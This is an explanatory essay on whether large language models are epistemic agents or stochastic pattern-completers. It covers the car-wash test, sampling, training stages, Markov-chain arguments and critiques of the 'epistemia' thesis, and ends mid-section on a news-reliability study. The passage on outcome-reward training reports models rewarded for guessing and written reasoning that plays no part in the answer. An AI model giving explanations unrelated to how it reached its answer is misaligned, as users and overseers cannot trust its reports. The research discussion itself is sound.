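# Are large language models epistemic agents or stochastic pattern-completers?

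## How language models work and what an epistemic agent is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for facts, explanations and advice. Some researchers and philosophers hold that the models evaluate claims well enough to count as "epistemic agents", or roughly, participants in the pursuit of knowledge. Others hold that the models produce wording that fits the question without evaluating any claims.

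Both sides can draw on an exchange from February 2026, described in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). A Mastodon user named Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, although he needed to drive to get the car there. Wrong answers to this question tend to read well. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of them, from Gemini and DeepSeek. One includes the claim that "it is definitely faster and more convenient to walk" and a list of reasons. The other begins by praising the question as trickier than it sounds, but still recommends walking, except for people with mobility issues.

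On one reading, the model has completed a pattern. Texts that weigh walking against driving over a short distance mostly advise walking, and the model's answer follows that pattern. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes language models in general as "stochastic pattern-completion systems" (stochastic means involving chance) that form no beliefs and differ from people at seven stages of judgement. On the other reading, the model has usable information about what a car wash is for, but the mention of 50 metres outweighed it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network that learns to predict text accurately is "learning a world model" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, The Yale Review).

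Wu and colleagues offer some support for the rival reading. They gave 12 models 1,145 questions that each contained a hidden obstacle, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, on questions the researchers had selected because they made a model fail. When the researchers asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, the models could often supply the missing fact. But they ran this check on cases where the model had already mentioned the obstacle and gone ahead anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about answers that never mention it.

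A correct answer is also hard to interpret. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could answer "drive" because it registers where the car has to be, or because it favours driving whatever the errand. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which changing a word or so, such as "couch" to "lamp", removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible choice. When the requirement no longer applied, ten models still chose the option suited to it in 12 to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. The most selective model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed the change about as well as the raters did. The models tested, which date from July 2026 or earlier, therefore do respond to the unstated requirement, but most do so less reliably than people.

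### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Mitchell's example is the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". After training, the model should assign a high probability to "deserved" and "expected" and a very low one to "grapes".

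To write an answer, the program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The model gives each token a score z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, which makes the choice less random, and raising it does the opposite.

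Li and colleagues gave the car-wash question, with the distance set at 100 metres, to seven models whose weights anyone can download. Their score was log p(walk) − log p(drive) at the point where the answer should come. Six of the seven favoured walking, with average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as probable as "drive", and a score of 13.8 means it is nearly a million times as probable. If those two words were the only options, the model that scored 2.2 would still answer "drive" about one time in ten at a temperature of 1, and about one time in eighty at a temperature of 0.5.

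Sampling is one reason a model can give different answers to the same question. In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a company blog post from February 2026, 11 models answered correctly on a single try, but only five did so ten times out of ten. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. When it was right, it explained, "You need the car at the car wash to wash it".

The random draw of the next token does little to settle whether language models are epistemic agents or stochastic pattern-completers. It happens only after the model has computed the probabilities, and a system could do a lot of computation or very little to produce them.

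### What the layers compute

That work takes place in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is initially the same wherever the token appears. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention calculates how relevant the other available tokens are to a given token and mixes information from them into its vector in proportion to their relevance. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information from "class" enter the vector for "it" (Millière and Buckner, 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Further arithmetic then transforms each vector separately. By the last layer, the vector at the end of the text contains the information the network uses to score possible next tokens.

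Changing the question a little at a time shows something of how these influences combine. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance is a good reason to choose between walking and driving. If the need to bring the car decided the answer, the car-wash curve would be flat, with "drive" preferred at every distance. In all seven models it had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve, shifted towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The six models that failed switched to "drive" only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the need for the car did affect the answer, but a short distance could outweigh it. This result fits neither reading comfortably, and because it covers only inputs and outputs, it leaves open what happens in between.

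Researchers can also study what happens inside the network between input and output. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the network's activity. This shows that the information is there, but not whether the network uses it, so they also change the activity and observe the effect on the output. Millière and Buckner describe an example from grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", a model has to match the verb to "keys" and ignore the nearer noun. When experimenters erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity, its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information. An internal representation is a pattern of activity that carries information and that later computation uses. Whether models have such representations of the world, as well as of grammar, is a separate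 question.

### Three stages of training

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a collection of text that may run to trillions of words. After each prediction, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates which weights contributed to the error, and a training program adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

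The second stage turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations, then on human preferences. People compare several answers to the same prompt, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This rewards helpfulness and politeness, but it rewards correctness only to the extent that the people comparing answers can recognize it.

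In the third stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a program scores the model's answers. The model makes many attempts at a problem that has a known solution or a test, such as a mathematics exercise or a coding task, and training raises the probability of the attempts that pass. Wu and colleagues credit one such method, group relative policy optimization, with part of the recent improvement in reasoning. This method compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i receives reward rᵢ, its weight in the update is (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, if two of eight attempts are correct and receive 1 while the rest receive 0, the correct ones get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so the model shifts towards whatever the successful attempts had in common.

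This stage matters to the dispute because, where a checker exists, it adjusts the weights according to whether answers are correct rather than how well they match text that people wrote. Everyday advice about car washes has no such checker. Developers have begun to use other language models to grade such answers against written criteria, but the reward is then only as reliable as the grader.

### Tools, retrieval and agent loops

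Many systems in use in 2026 consist of a model plus what the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the prompt, processes the output and keeps track of the task. With retrieval, the harness searches a set of documents or the web and adds what it finds to the prompt. With tools, the model writes a request, for example to run a program, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to the prompt. An agent loop repeats this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is finished. A coding agent can write a function, run the tests, receive an error message and improve the function without human help.

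Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that retrieval and tools compensate for a missing ability. In their view, connecting a text generator to outside sources makes the system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That may be fair to the model alone, but it is less clearly fair to the whole system, because a failed test is a fact about the world, or at least about the code, and it changes what the system does next.

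A model's instructions and the product it runs in can also change its answers. Jo studied the car-wash problem because an interview-coaching product correctly answered "drive" while every standalone model in the comparison answered "walk". Such improvements need checking, though. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering, the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8% on their broader test. The same instruction did not improve its results on the 100 matched pairs, because the model also applied requirements that did not exist.

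### Two senses of "epistemic agent"

In the narrow sense, an epistemic agent forms beliefs, tests them and revises them. *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) gives the example of Claire, who grew up in a racist environment believing that white people are superior and later learns that no scientific evidence supports this. She exercises epistemic agency if she gives up the belief, or at least stops relying on it when deciding how to treat people. In the broad sense, an epistemic agent pursues goals of knowledge and changes what others know or how they weigh evidence. An archivist who reorganises a public collection is an agent in this sense because she affects what later historians will find, whatever she believes about the documents. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction from the philosophers Gunn and Lynch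 and bases its account of AI on the broad sense, leaving the narrow one in dispute.

In the narrow sense, an epistemic agent need not have good judgement. Simion, in *On Exercising Epistemic Agency*, distinguishes a person from a thermometer by the person's capacity to respond to evidence. She also imagines George, who has this capacity but fails to use it when women speak, so he believes a male colleague known for lying over a female expert. George is still an epistemic agent, though a bad one. By this standard, neither a right nor a wrong answer about a car wash shows whether a model has the capacity.

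### Reliability, belief and reliance

Three questions about a language model are often confused: whether its outputs are reliable, whether it has beliefs, and whether people are right to rely on it. People are right to rely on a thermometer within its range because it is reliable there, even though it has no beliefs. A man who dismisses what women tell him has beliefs, but he is unreliable about anything he might have learned from them. Marchal and colleagues note that, on some theories of knowledge, a system that dependably tracks the truth can give justified outputs without understanding anything.

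Whether it is reasonable to rely on a model also depends on what is at stake for the user, whether the answer is easy to check, and how far success on one question carries over to the next. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of seven models that correctly favoured driving to the car wash, and it did so on all six wordings of the question. It favoured driving because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. On 142 questions with other hidden requirements, it came last of 14 models, with 70.6% correct. A user who trusted its answer about the car wash would have been right to do so, but wrong to take that answer as a sign of general good sense.

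Whether a model is conscious is a different question from whether it has beliefs, and Millière and Buckner discuss the two separately. One can argue about what a model represents or how it responds to evidence without settling whether it experiences anything.

### Where "stochastic parrot" came from

The phrase "stochastic parrot" is older than ChatGPT. Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed under a pseudonym, introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They submitted the paper in October 2020. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Much of the paper concerns other things: the energy that training consumes, the prejudices in text from the internet, and datasets too large for anyone to document.

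"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only forms. In this account, the model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine in the data. Readers find the result coherent because people habitually look for an intention behind words. The paper illustrates this with a passage in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, supplied a detailed life story for the leader of a Russian mercenary group.

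Arguments of this kind can commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which is to conclude that predicting tokens is all a model does because it learned by predicting tokens. This overlooks the later stages of training and treats the training goal as a full description of how the system works. Finding out what a trained model does internally requires experiments. Bender and colleagues' second point, however, does not depend on how training works. They proposed distinguishing communication from mere output by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces.

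## The argument that models complete patterns and do not judge

Quattrociocchi and colleagues go further than the paper that introduced "stochastic parrots". They describe text generation formally, compare it stage by stage with human judgement, and conclude that language models are not epistemic agents. Their December 2025 paper is an essay that cites experiments but reports no new ones, so much depends on whether its steps follow. In outline, the argument runs:

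1. A language model writes by computing probabilities for the next token and sampling from them. This amounts to a random walk on a graph of tokens.
2. Training fits those probabilities to text that people wrote. Nothing in the system aims at correctness, so true and false continuations differ only in how probable they are.
3. To form a belief, a system must be able to test a claim against evidence and to withdraw or revise it.
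4. Human judgement has seven stages that tie it to the world. At each of them a language model does something different in kind.
5. More data, more parameters, retrieval and tools make the text more convincing but do not supply what is missing.
6. Therefore language models form no beliefs and are not epistemic agents.
7. People take fluent and confident wording as a sign that a claim is reliable.
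8. Therefore, when people get answers from language models, plausible wording can take the place of evaluation, even if the answers are correct.

The third step uses the narrow sense of "epistemic agent". The argument has much less bearing on the broad sense, although the paper also denies that models have goals of their own.

### A random walk on a graph of tokens

The formal part of the paper starts with a vocabulary V, the set of tokens a model can write. These tokens are the nodes of a graph G = (V, E), where E is a set of arrows from one token to another. Each arrow is weighted by the probability of moving along it. The text so far is the context cₜ = (w₁, …, wₜ), where wₜ is the latest token. Given this context, the model assigns a probability to every token in V, and the program draws the next token, wₜ₊₁, from the resulting distribution P(· | cₜ).

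An answer is then a path through the graph, like the route of a walker who picks a street at random at each junction, with some streets more likely than others. The temperature setting changes how often the walker takes an unlikely street. Common phrases and familiar framings form regions that the walker seldom leaves, which can look like a settled opinion. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute this to frequency alone. They argue that no place in the graph corresponds to the truth and that "the system does not converge, it transits". Because the same process produces true and false sentences, they regard hallucinations, fluent statements with no basis in fact, as its expected output and not as a malfunction.

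### The seven faults and the definition of epistemia

The paper's title comes from its comparison with human judgement. According to the paper, each "fault line" is a stage where people and language models diverge.

| Fault | What people do | What a language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and intentions in a situation | Splits a string into tokens |
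| Experience | Use remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Uses statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Judge under the influence of emotions and goals | Computes without aims or preferences |
| Causality | Reason with causal models and imagine alternatives | Relies on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and error, and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an output |
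| Value | Commit themselves to judgements that have consequences for them | Predicts likely wording, with nothing at stake |

The metacognitive difference, if it is real, would matter much more to the conclusion than the lack of emotions. A system without emotions might still test a claim against evidence, but a system with no way of registering an error could not revise a belief.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues define epistemia as "the structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". The user has an answer and feels they know something, but nobody has judged whether the answer is true. According to the paper, this condition does not depend on how often the system is wrong, and it persists even when every answer is accurate.

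On this account, there is a problem even when a chatbot correctly tells someone whether two medicines are safe to take together, because the person has accepted a claim that neither they nor the system evaluated. But a person who asks a pharmacist does not weigh the evidence either. The supposed difference is that the pharmacist did, or learned from someone who did. The claim about accurate answers therefore depends on the earlier conclusion that a model evaluates nothing. If that conclusion is false, believing a chatbot is closer to ordinary reliance on testimony.

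One part of the warning concerns how chatbots present information, and it would apply even if the model had weighed its sources well. A search engine returns several documents and leaves the user to compare them, while a chatbot usually returns one answer, which may not show where the sources disagree.

The definition has also shifted. The 2025 paper calls epistemia an "architectural phenomenon" and denies that it is a psychological quirk. Quattrociocchi's 2026 Scientific American article, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". The two definitions suggest different remedies, since better checking could correct a flaw in interpretation but would not change the architecture. Perhaps the most charitable reading combines them, so that epistemia occurs when the model supplies unevaluated text and the reader accepts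 it without evaluation. On that reading, a nurse who checks the chatbot's answer in a drug database avoids epistemia while using the same model.

### The next token depends on the whole context

The arrows in the graph run from one token to the next, but P(· | cₜ) depends on the entire context. A process is Markov if its next state depends only on its present state. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) notes that a language model corresponds to a Markov chain on tokens if the next-token probabilities depend on the last token alone. In practice, they also depend on earlier tokens. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call their process "time-inhomogeneous", meaning that the probabilities can change from one step to the next. This does not remove the difficulty, because the next token in such a process would still depend only on the current token and the number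 of steps so far.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) describes a very small model trained on a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit depends on whether the sum of the previous three is even. If an even sum gives 0 and an odd sum gives 1, the next digit is 0 after 1, 1, 0 but 1 after 1, 0, 0. Both contexts end in 0, so a graph with only two nodes and fixed weights cannot produce the sequence.

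The first premise can be repaired by treating whole contexts as the states, so that each node of the graph is an entire text. The context 1, 1, 0 then leads to 1, 0, 0, which leads to 0, 0, 1. Contexts of one to three digits give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the next state depends only on the present one. Zekri and colleagues proved that the same construction works for any language model with a finite vocabulary and a limited context.

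A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context length of 1,000 tokens allow 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different contexts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. For GPT-3, Zekri and colleagues estimate about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Most of these contexts are gibberish, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) points out that only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly follow a word such as "cat". But if only ten tokens could follow each token, there would still be more than 10¹⁰⁰³ contexts of 1,000 tokens.

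No computer could store a row of probabilities for every possible context, and no collection of text could supply the figures, so the model has to compute the probabilities, including those for contexts that never appeared in training. In the toy case, one could list what follows each of the eight three-digit contexts, or add up the digits and check whether the sum is even. If the rule covered the previous 1,000 digits, the list would need about 10³⁰¹ rows, while the instruction to add and check would be no longer than before. The graph would be the same for both methods.

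Philosophers have long thought that how a system arrives at its replies affects whether it is intelligent. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that had a stored reply to anything a questioner might type. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report a consensus that Blockhead would not be intelligent, however well it conversed. They suggest treating the idea that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis and looking for evidence against it. The random-walk description fits Blockhead as well as it fits a system that works out its replies, so it cannot help test that hypothesis.

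Quattrociocchi and colleagues could accept all of this. Their notation includes the full context, and they describe the network as approximating a function, with scale bringing "coverage and interpolation, not epistemic access". They could reply that a model handles a new context by blending what it learned from similar ones, which is not evaluation. This could be true of much that models do. Neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, as Millière and Buckner mention, so the size of the graph does not rule out a lot of retrieval. But the graph does not support the claim that models only blend. That claim is a hypothesis about what happens inside the network, and it needs support from experiments.

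The paper also calls text generation "an ergodic process", roughly one whose long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. Zekri and colleagues proved that if a model went on writing indefinitely, the frequency of each context would approach a fixed value whatever the prompt. In their toy model this took about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but had not happened after a million steps at 0.2.

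For a full-sized model, the theorem has little to do with answering questions. After n tokens, the distance from the long-run frequency is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where K is the length of the context and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full-length context to another in K steps. GPT-3 had a context of 2,048 tokens, so the exponent stays at or below zero until the text reaches 4,096 tokens, and the bound guarantees nothing before then. A 300-token reply ends long before the prompt's influence has to fade. We therefore can't tell whether the reply took account of the question from the fact that the process would eventually lose track of it.

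### Whether a stochastic process can have beliefs

Even with the right graph, describing a system as a stochastic process does not show that it has no beliefs. Neuroscientists describe parts of the brain this way too. In *Stochastic Computations in Cortical Microcircuit Models*, Habenschuss, Jonke and Maass (2013) proved that detailed models of small circuits in the cortex are Markov processes that approach a stationary distribution, much as the chain of contexts does.

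Predicting what such a circuit will do next requires knowing the timing of every recent spike, not just which neurons are firing now. The relevant window is about 100 milliseconds in standard models and up to several seconds in more complex ones. As with a language model, the process is Markov only if its state is defined to include some of its past.

Habenschuss and colleagues also showed that a random process can favour correct answers. They encoded the rules of Sudoku in the connections of a simulated network, so that its most probable states represented correct or nearly correct solutions. The network moved at random among states but spent most of its time in those that broke few rules or none. Whether a random walk is related to correctness therefore depends on where its probabilities come from. A related paper, *Neural Dynamics as Sampling* (Buesing, Bill and colleagues, 2011), showed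 that under some conditions the random firing of neurons amounts to probabilistic inference, the combining of evidence with prior expectations.

These are models of small circuits, with simulations of up to 5,000 neurons, and they do not prove that a whole brain is a Markov process. They do show that randomness alone is not enough to conclude that a system lacks beliefs.

The redescription fallacy is to treat "predicting the next token" as a full account of a model. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that this description undermines talk of beliefs only if it competes with explanations that cite beliefs. Usually one can explain why a person reached for a glass by citing thirst or by citing neurons, and the second explanation does not make the first false. Millière and Buckner make the point with a piano, which produces harmony even though it works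 by hammers striking strings. Anyone who claims that token prediction rules out belief therefore has to explain why neural firing does not.

Grzankowski and colleagues add that "predicting the next token" covers many different tasks. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and giving the conclusion of a syllogism is a logic task. The description also gives little help in forecasting which questions a model will get wrong, whereas attributing a particular ability to the model yields testable forecasts. They accept that training can sometimes explain an ability away. For example, a model trained on people's reports of their experiences will produce similar reports whether or not it has experiences.

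A defender of the paper can reply that its argument never rested on randomness alone. The results of people's actions shape the probabilities in a brain, whereas text shapes those in a language model. The defender could also point out that the cortical models leave out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, where much of a person's learning takes place. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, although it can adapt to information in its context. This is a better argument than the one from the graph, but it relies more on the premise that nothing in a language model's training aims at correctness.

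### Training that rewards correct answers

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that training on human preferences adjusts a model's statistical tendencies without giving it goals. They do not discuss reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which was already important when they wrote. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Guo, Yang and colleagues had published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) three months before the Quattrociocchi paper appeared.

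Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that text generation contains "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". For questions with known answers, training that rewards correct answers introduces such a break, because it raises the probability of the attempts that were right. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version of this reward, in which a wrong answer gets 0 however fluent and confident it is.

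It is less clear how much this training adds to a model's abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tracked a model through such training. The share of training problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The second measure includes problems the model rarely solves, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. The result suggests that training made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally, but made some rare solutions rarer.

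The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an analysis in which training made material changes at fewer than 3% of token positions, and the token it favoured was always among the original model's top five. The survey concludes that training mostly sharpens selection where a model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that this limit is hard to pass because, if every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, and it proposes a training curriculum to get round this.

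The dispute over new abilities is partly irrelevant to the argument about epistemic agents, because a process that only selects among answers a model could already write still selects them by whether they are correct. The premise that nothing in the system aims at correctness is therefore false as a general statement about language models in 2025 and 2026.

Defenders of the pattern-completion argument could reply most directly that the checking happens outside the model. During training, a program compares the model's answers with the correct ones, but no such program is present when a user later asks a question. That is true, but a student's arithmetic also depends partly on marks a teacher gave years ago. Past testing can produce a method that still works after the testing stops. Whether it has done so in a particular model depends on what the model computes.

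Another reply is that rewarding right answers also rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than "I don't know". *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this as a key limitation of the method. But developers can change the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) asks the model for a confidence q along with its answer and subtracts a penalty of (q − 1)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². A model that is right 60% of the time would average 0.36 by stating 60% confidence but only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Because p² rises with p, the model also gains nothing by choosing an answer it can be sure is wrong.

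Some evidence for this argument comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its written reasoning short at each token, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40 tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer as training went on. On 18, it had almost no influence by the end, so the model had in effect settled on its answer before writing the reasoning.

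Accuracy still improved. On the tasks where the reasoning had little influence, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. But on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important. Yu and colleagues could also restore its influence, either by first training the model on a small set of good worked examples or by directly rewarding that influence.

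So a model's explanation can be plausible text that played no part in producing the answer, which is close to the paper's claim about models in general. This is a reason not to treat written reasoning as proof of judgement, but the model may still have evaluated the answer in its layers before the explanation began. The experiments also used small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

The paper's best defence is to narrow its claim. Many of the judgements it raises concerns about have no checker, such as whether a newspaper is trustworthy or which account of a political event is fairer. The premise remains plausible for those questions. The conclusion would then apply to some uses of language models more than to others, whereas the paper presents it as a consequence of the models' architecture.

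### Split words and intuitive physics

The parsing fault arises before any of this computation. People perceive a scene already organised into objects, other people and their intentions, whereas a language model starts from tokens, the pieces into which a program called a tokenizer cuts text. The paper's example is "therapist", which a tokenizer might split into "the" and "rapist". It also cites studies in which splitting distorted the meaning of Chinese characters or hid a negating prefix.

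Millière and Buckner report that GPT-3's tokenizer treated 940 as one token but split 941 into 9 and 41, which helps to explain why models have struggled with arithmetic on long numbers. Similarly, a model asked to count the letter r in "strawberry" has no direct access to the letters if it receives the word as "str", "aw" and "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit of perception and argue that it does not support strong conclusions about the ability to reason. For example, a person who cannot read a distant sign may still understand traffic rules.

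The paper's comparison is also uneven because it sets the first operation in a language model beside the finished product of human perception. The eye's light-sensitive cells do not identify therapists either; later stages of processing do. In a language model, the layers after the tokenizer combine each piece with the others, so the vectors for "the" and "rapist" can come to carry information about a profession when the surrounding text concerns an appointment. Showing that the split damages understanding would require evidence that it makes the model's answers about therapists worse.

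Human perception and tokenization still differ in a way that could support the argument. People's expectations affect how they perceive a scene as they look at it, and a second look can reorganise what they see. A tokenizer splits words before the network runs, and the network can compensate for those splits but cannot change them. This explains some strange errors well, but a system with poor access to spelling can still form beliefs about other things.

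The experience fault is broader. People remember particular events and attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and from early childhood they expect unsupported objects to fall and solid ones not to pass through each other. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models have only correlations in text about such matters, and may therefore accept a physical impossibility if similar scenarios are often written about. They cite failures by models that process both images and text, and cases in which models lost track of what a character believed. In his Scientific American article, Quattrociocchi compares a chatbot to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body.

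The car-wash questions and similar ones give some support to the idea that models lack physical knowledge, since carrying water in a slotted spoon is a problem in intuitive physics. But in the cases that Wu and colleagues checked, the models could often supply the missing fact separately, so their errors look more like a failure to use physical knowledge at the right moment than a lack of it.

People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with a riddle about a surgeon who says "that boy is my son" after a crash has killed the boy's father. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Models have still given this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother was the one who died. In both cases, a familiar question seems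 to prompt its usual answer before the details are checked. Human memory is also partly associative. People who study a list with "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on it.

These parallels show that an error of this type does not by itself establish that the knowledge is missing, though a model's knowledge of the physical world may still be worse than a child's. The paper often argues from what a model lacks at the outset, such as an "innate sense of object solidity or gravity", which leaves open what it might learn later. A model could learn from enough descriptions of falling objects that unsupported things fall, as people learn from books about places they have never visited.

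The authors have a good answer to that last comparison. A reader of travel books has visited other places and can use that experience to interpret the descriptions, while a model trained only on text has no such experience. They are also right that a model has no memory of learning a fact, so it cannot use one to judge whether the source was reliable at the time. External memory can store past conversations, but it does not record how the model learned each fact in training.

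### Cabitza and Colombo on the wrong comparison

In *Beyond Epistemia*, published in July, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning but object to the argument that supports it. They agree that fluent text can pass for knowledge when nobody has checked it, and that a language model has no lived experience, no purposes of its own and no responsibility for what it writes. But they object that the paper they criticise compares a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model that lacks the tools, documents, users and organisations that surround it in practice. In their view, part of the contrast comes from what the comparison includes for the person and leaves out for the model.

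Cabitza and Colombo question the seven-stage diagram for the same reason. It pairs tokenization with perception and text integration with reasoning, as though humans and language models had the same design with different parts. They compare this to pairing the movement of a pen with the interpretation of the legal argument written with it. A court may need both, but studying the pen more closely would not reveal whether the argument was sound.

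The comparison also overstates how well people reason. People often mistake correlation for cause, express too much confidence, and draw conclusions too early. Scientists limit these errors through written records, replication and critical reviewers. A fairer comparison would be between an unaided person and an unaided model, or between a laboratory that uses models and one that does not.

Cabitza and Colombo describe two clinicians who use the same model. One uses the model on its own. The other uses it within a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict. This clinician must check and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The model may work identically for both, but the second clinician can trace a claim to its source and is responsible for accepting it. Quattrociocchi and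 colleagues classify such additions as "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions". Cabitza and Colombo argue that this verdict follows only if knowledge has to come from abilities inside the model. They locate knowledge in the whole practice of asking, checking and taking responsibility.

They call the underlying problem "epistemic schizologia", the separation of text that looks like knowledge from the practices that could justify it. Hallucination is one symptom. The problem can also affect true statements, for example when one presents a disputed interpretation as settled and gives the reader no way to find out that it is disputed.

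However, some additions to a model do not help. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes tools by what they return. A database query or a sensor can provide information about the world, and a sorting program can reliably rearrange that information. A second language model acting as a "risk expert" returns another generated claim. If the software records that claim as an observation, the claim gains authority but no evidence. This distinction supports the suspicion that some systems merely look more reliable, but it counts against treating all tools alike, because a query to an accurate database does add evidence.

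Quattrociocchi and colleagues can reply that their question was whether a language model is an epistemic agent, and Cabitza and Colombo agree with their answer. The better clinical system works because the people who wrote the guideline evaluated the evidence and the clinician evaluates the result. On both accounts, nothing in the system would judge without those people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also spend several pages on disclosure, human review and professional standards, and Cabitza and Colombo endorse most of those proposals. Cabitza and Colombo's objection therefore does little to show that models have beliefs, but it does count against the inference that, because a model lacks beliefs, a practice that relies on it cannot produce knowledge.

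## Experiments on rating news outlets and on deciding when to answer

According to the claim that plausible wording replaces judgement, models reach their verdicts through associations between words, even when the verdicts are right, and people accept those verdicts without checking them. Quattrociocchi has co-written an experimental paper on each part of the claim.

### Six models and 2,286 news outlets

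In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six models to do something that seems to call for judgement, which was to decide whether a news outlet is reliable. They compared the models' answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose reviewers look at matters such as editorial standards, corrections and site ownership. They started with 7,715 English-language sites and kept the 2,286 that they could download and that all six models classified in the required format. NewsGuard rates 1,188 of these as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

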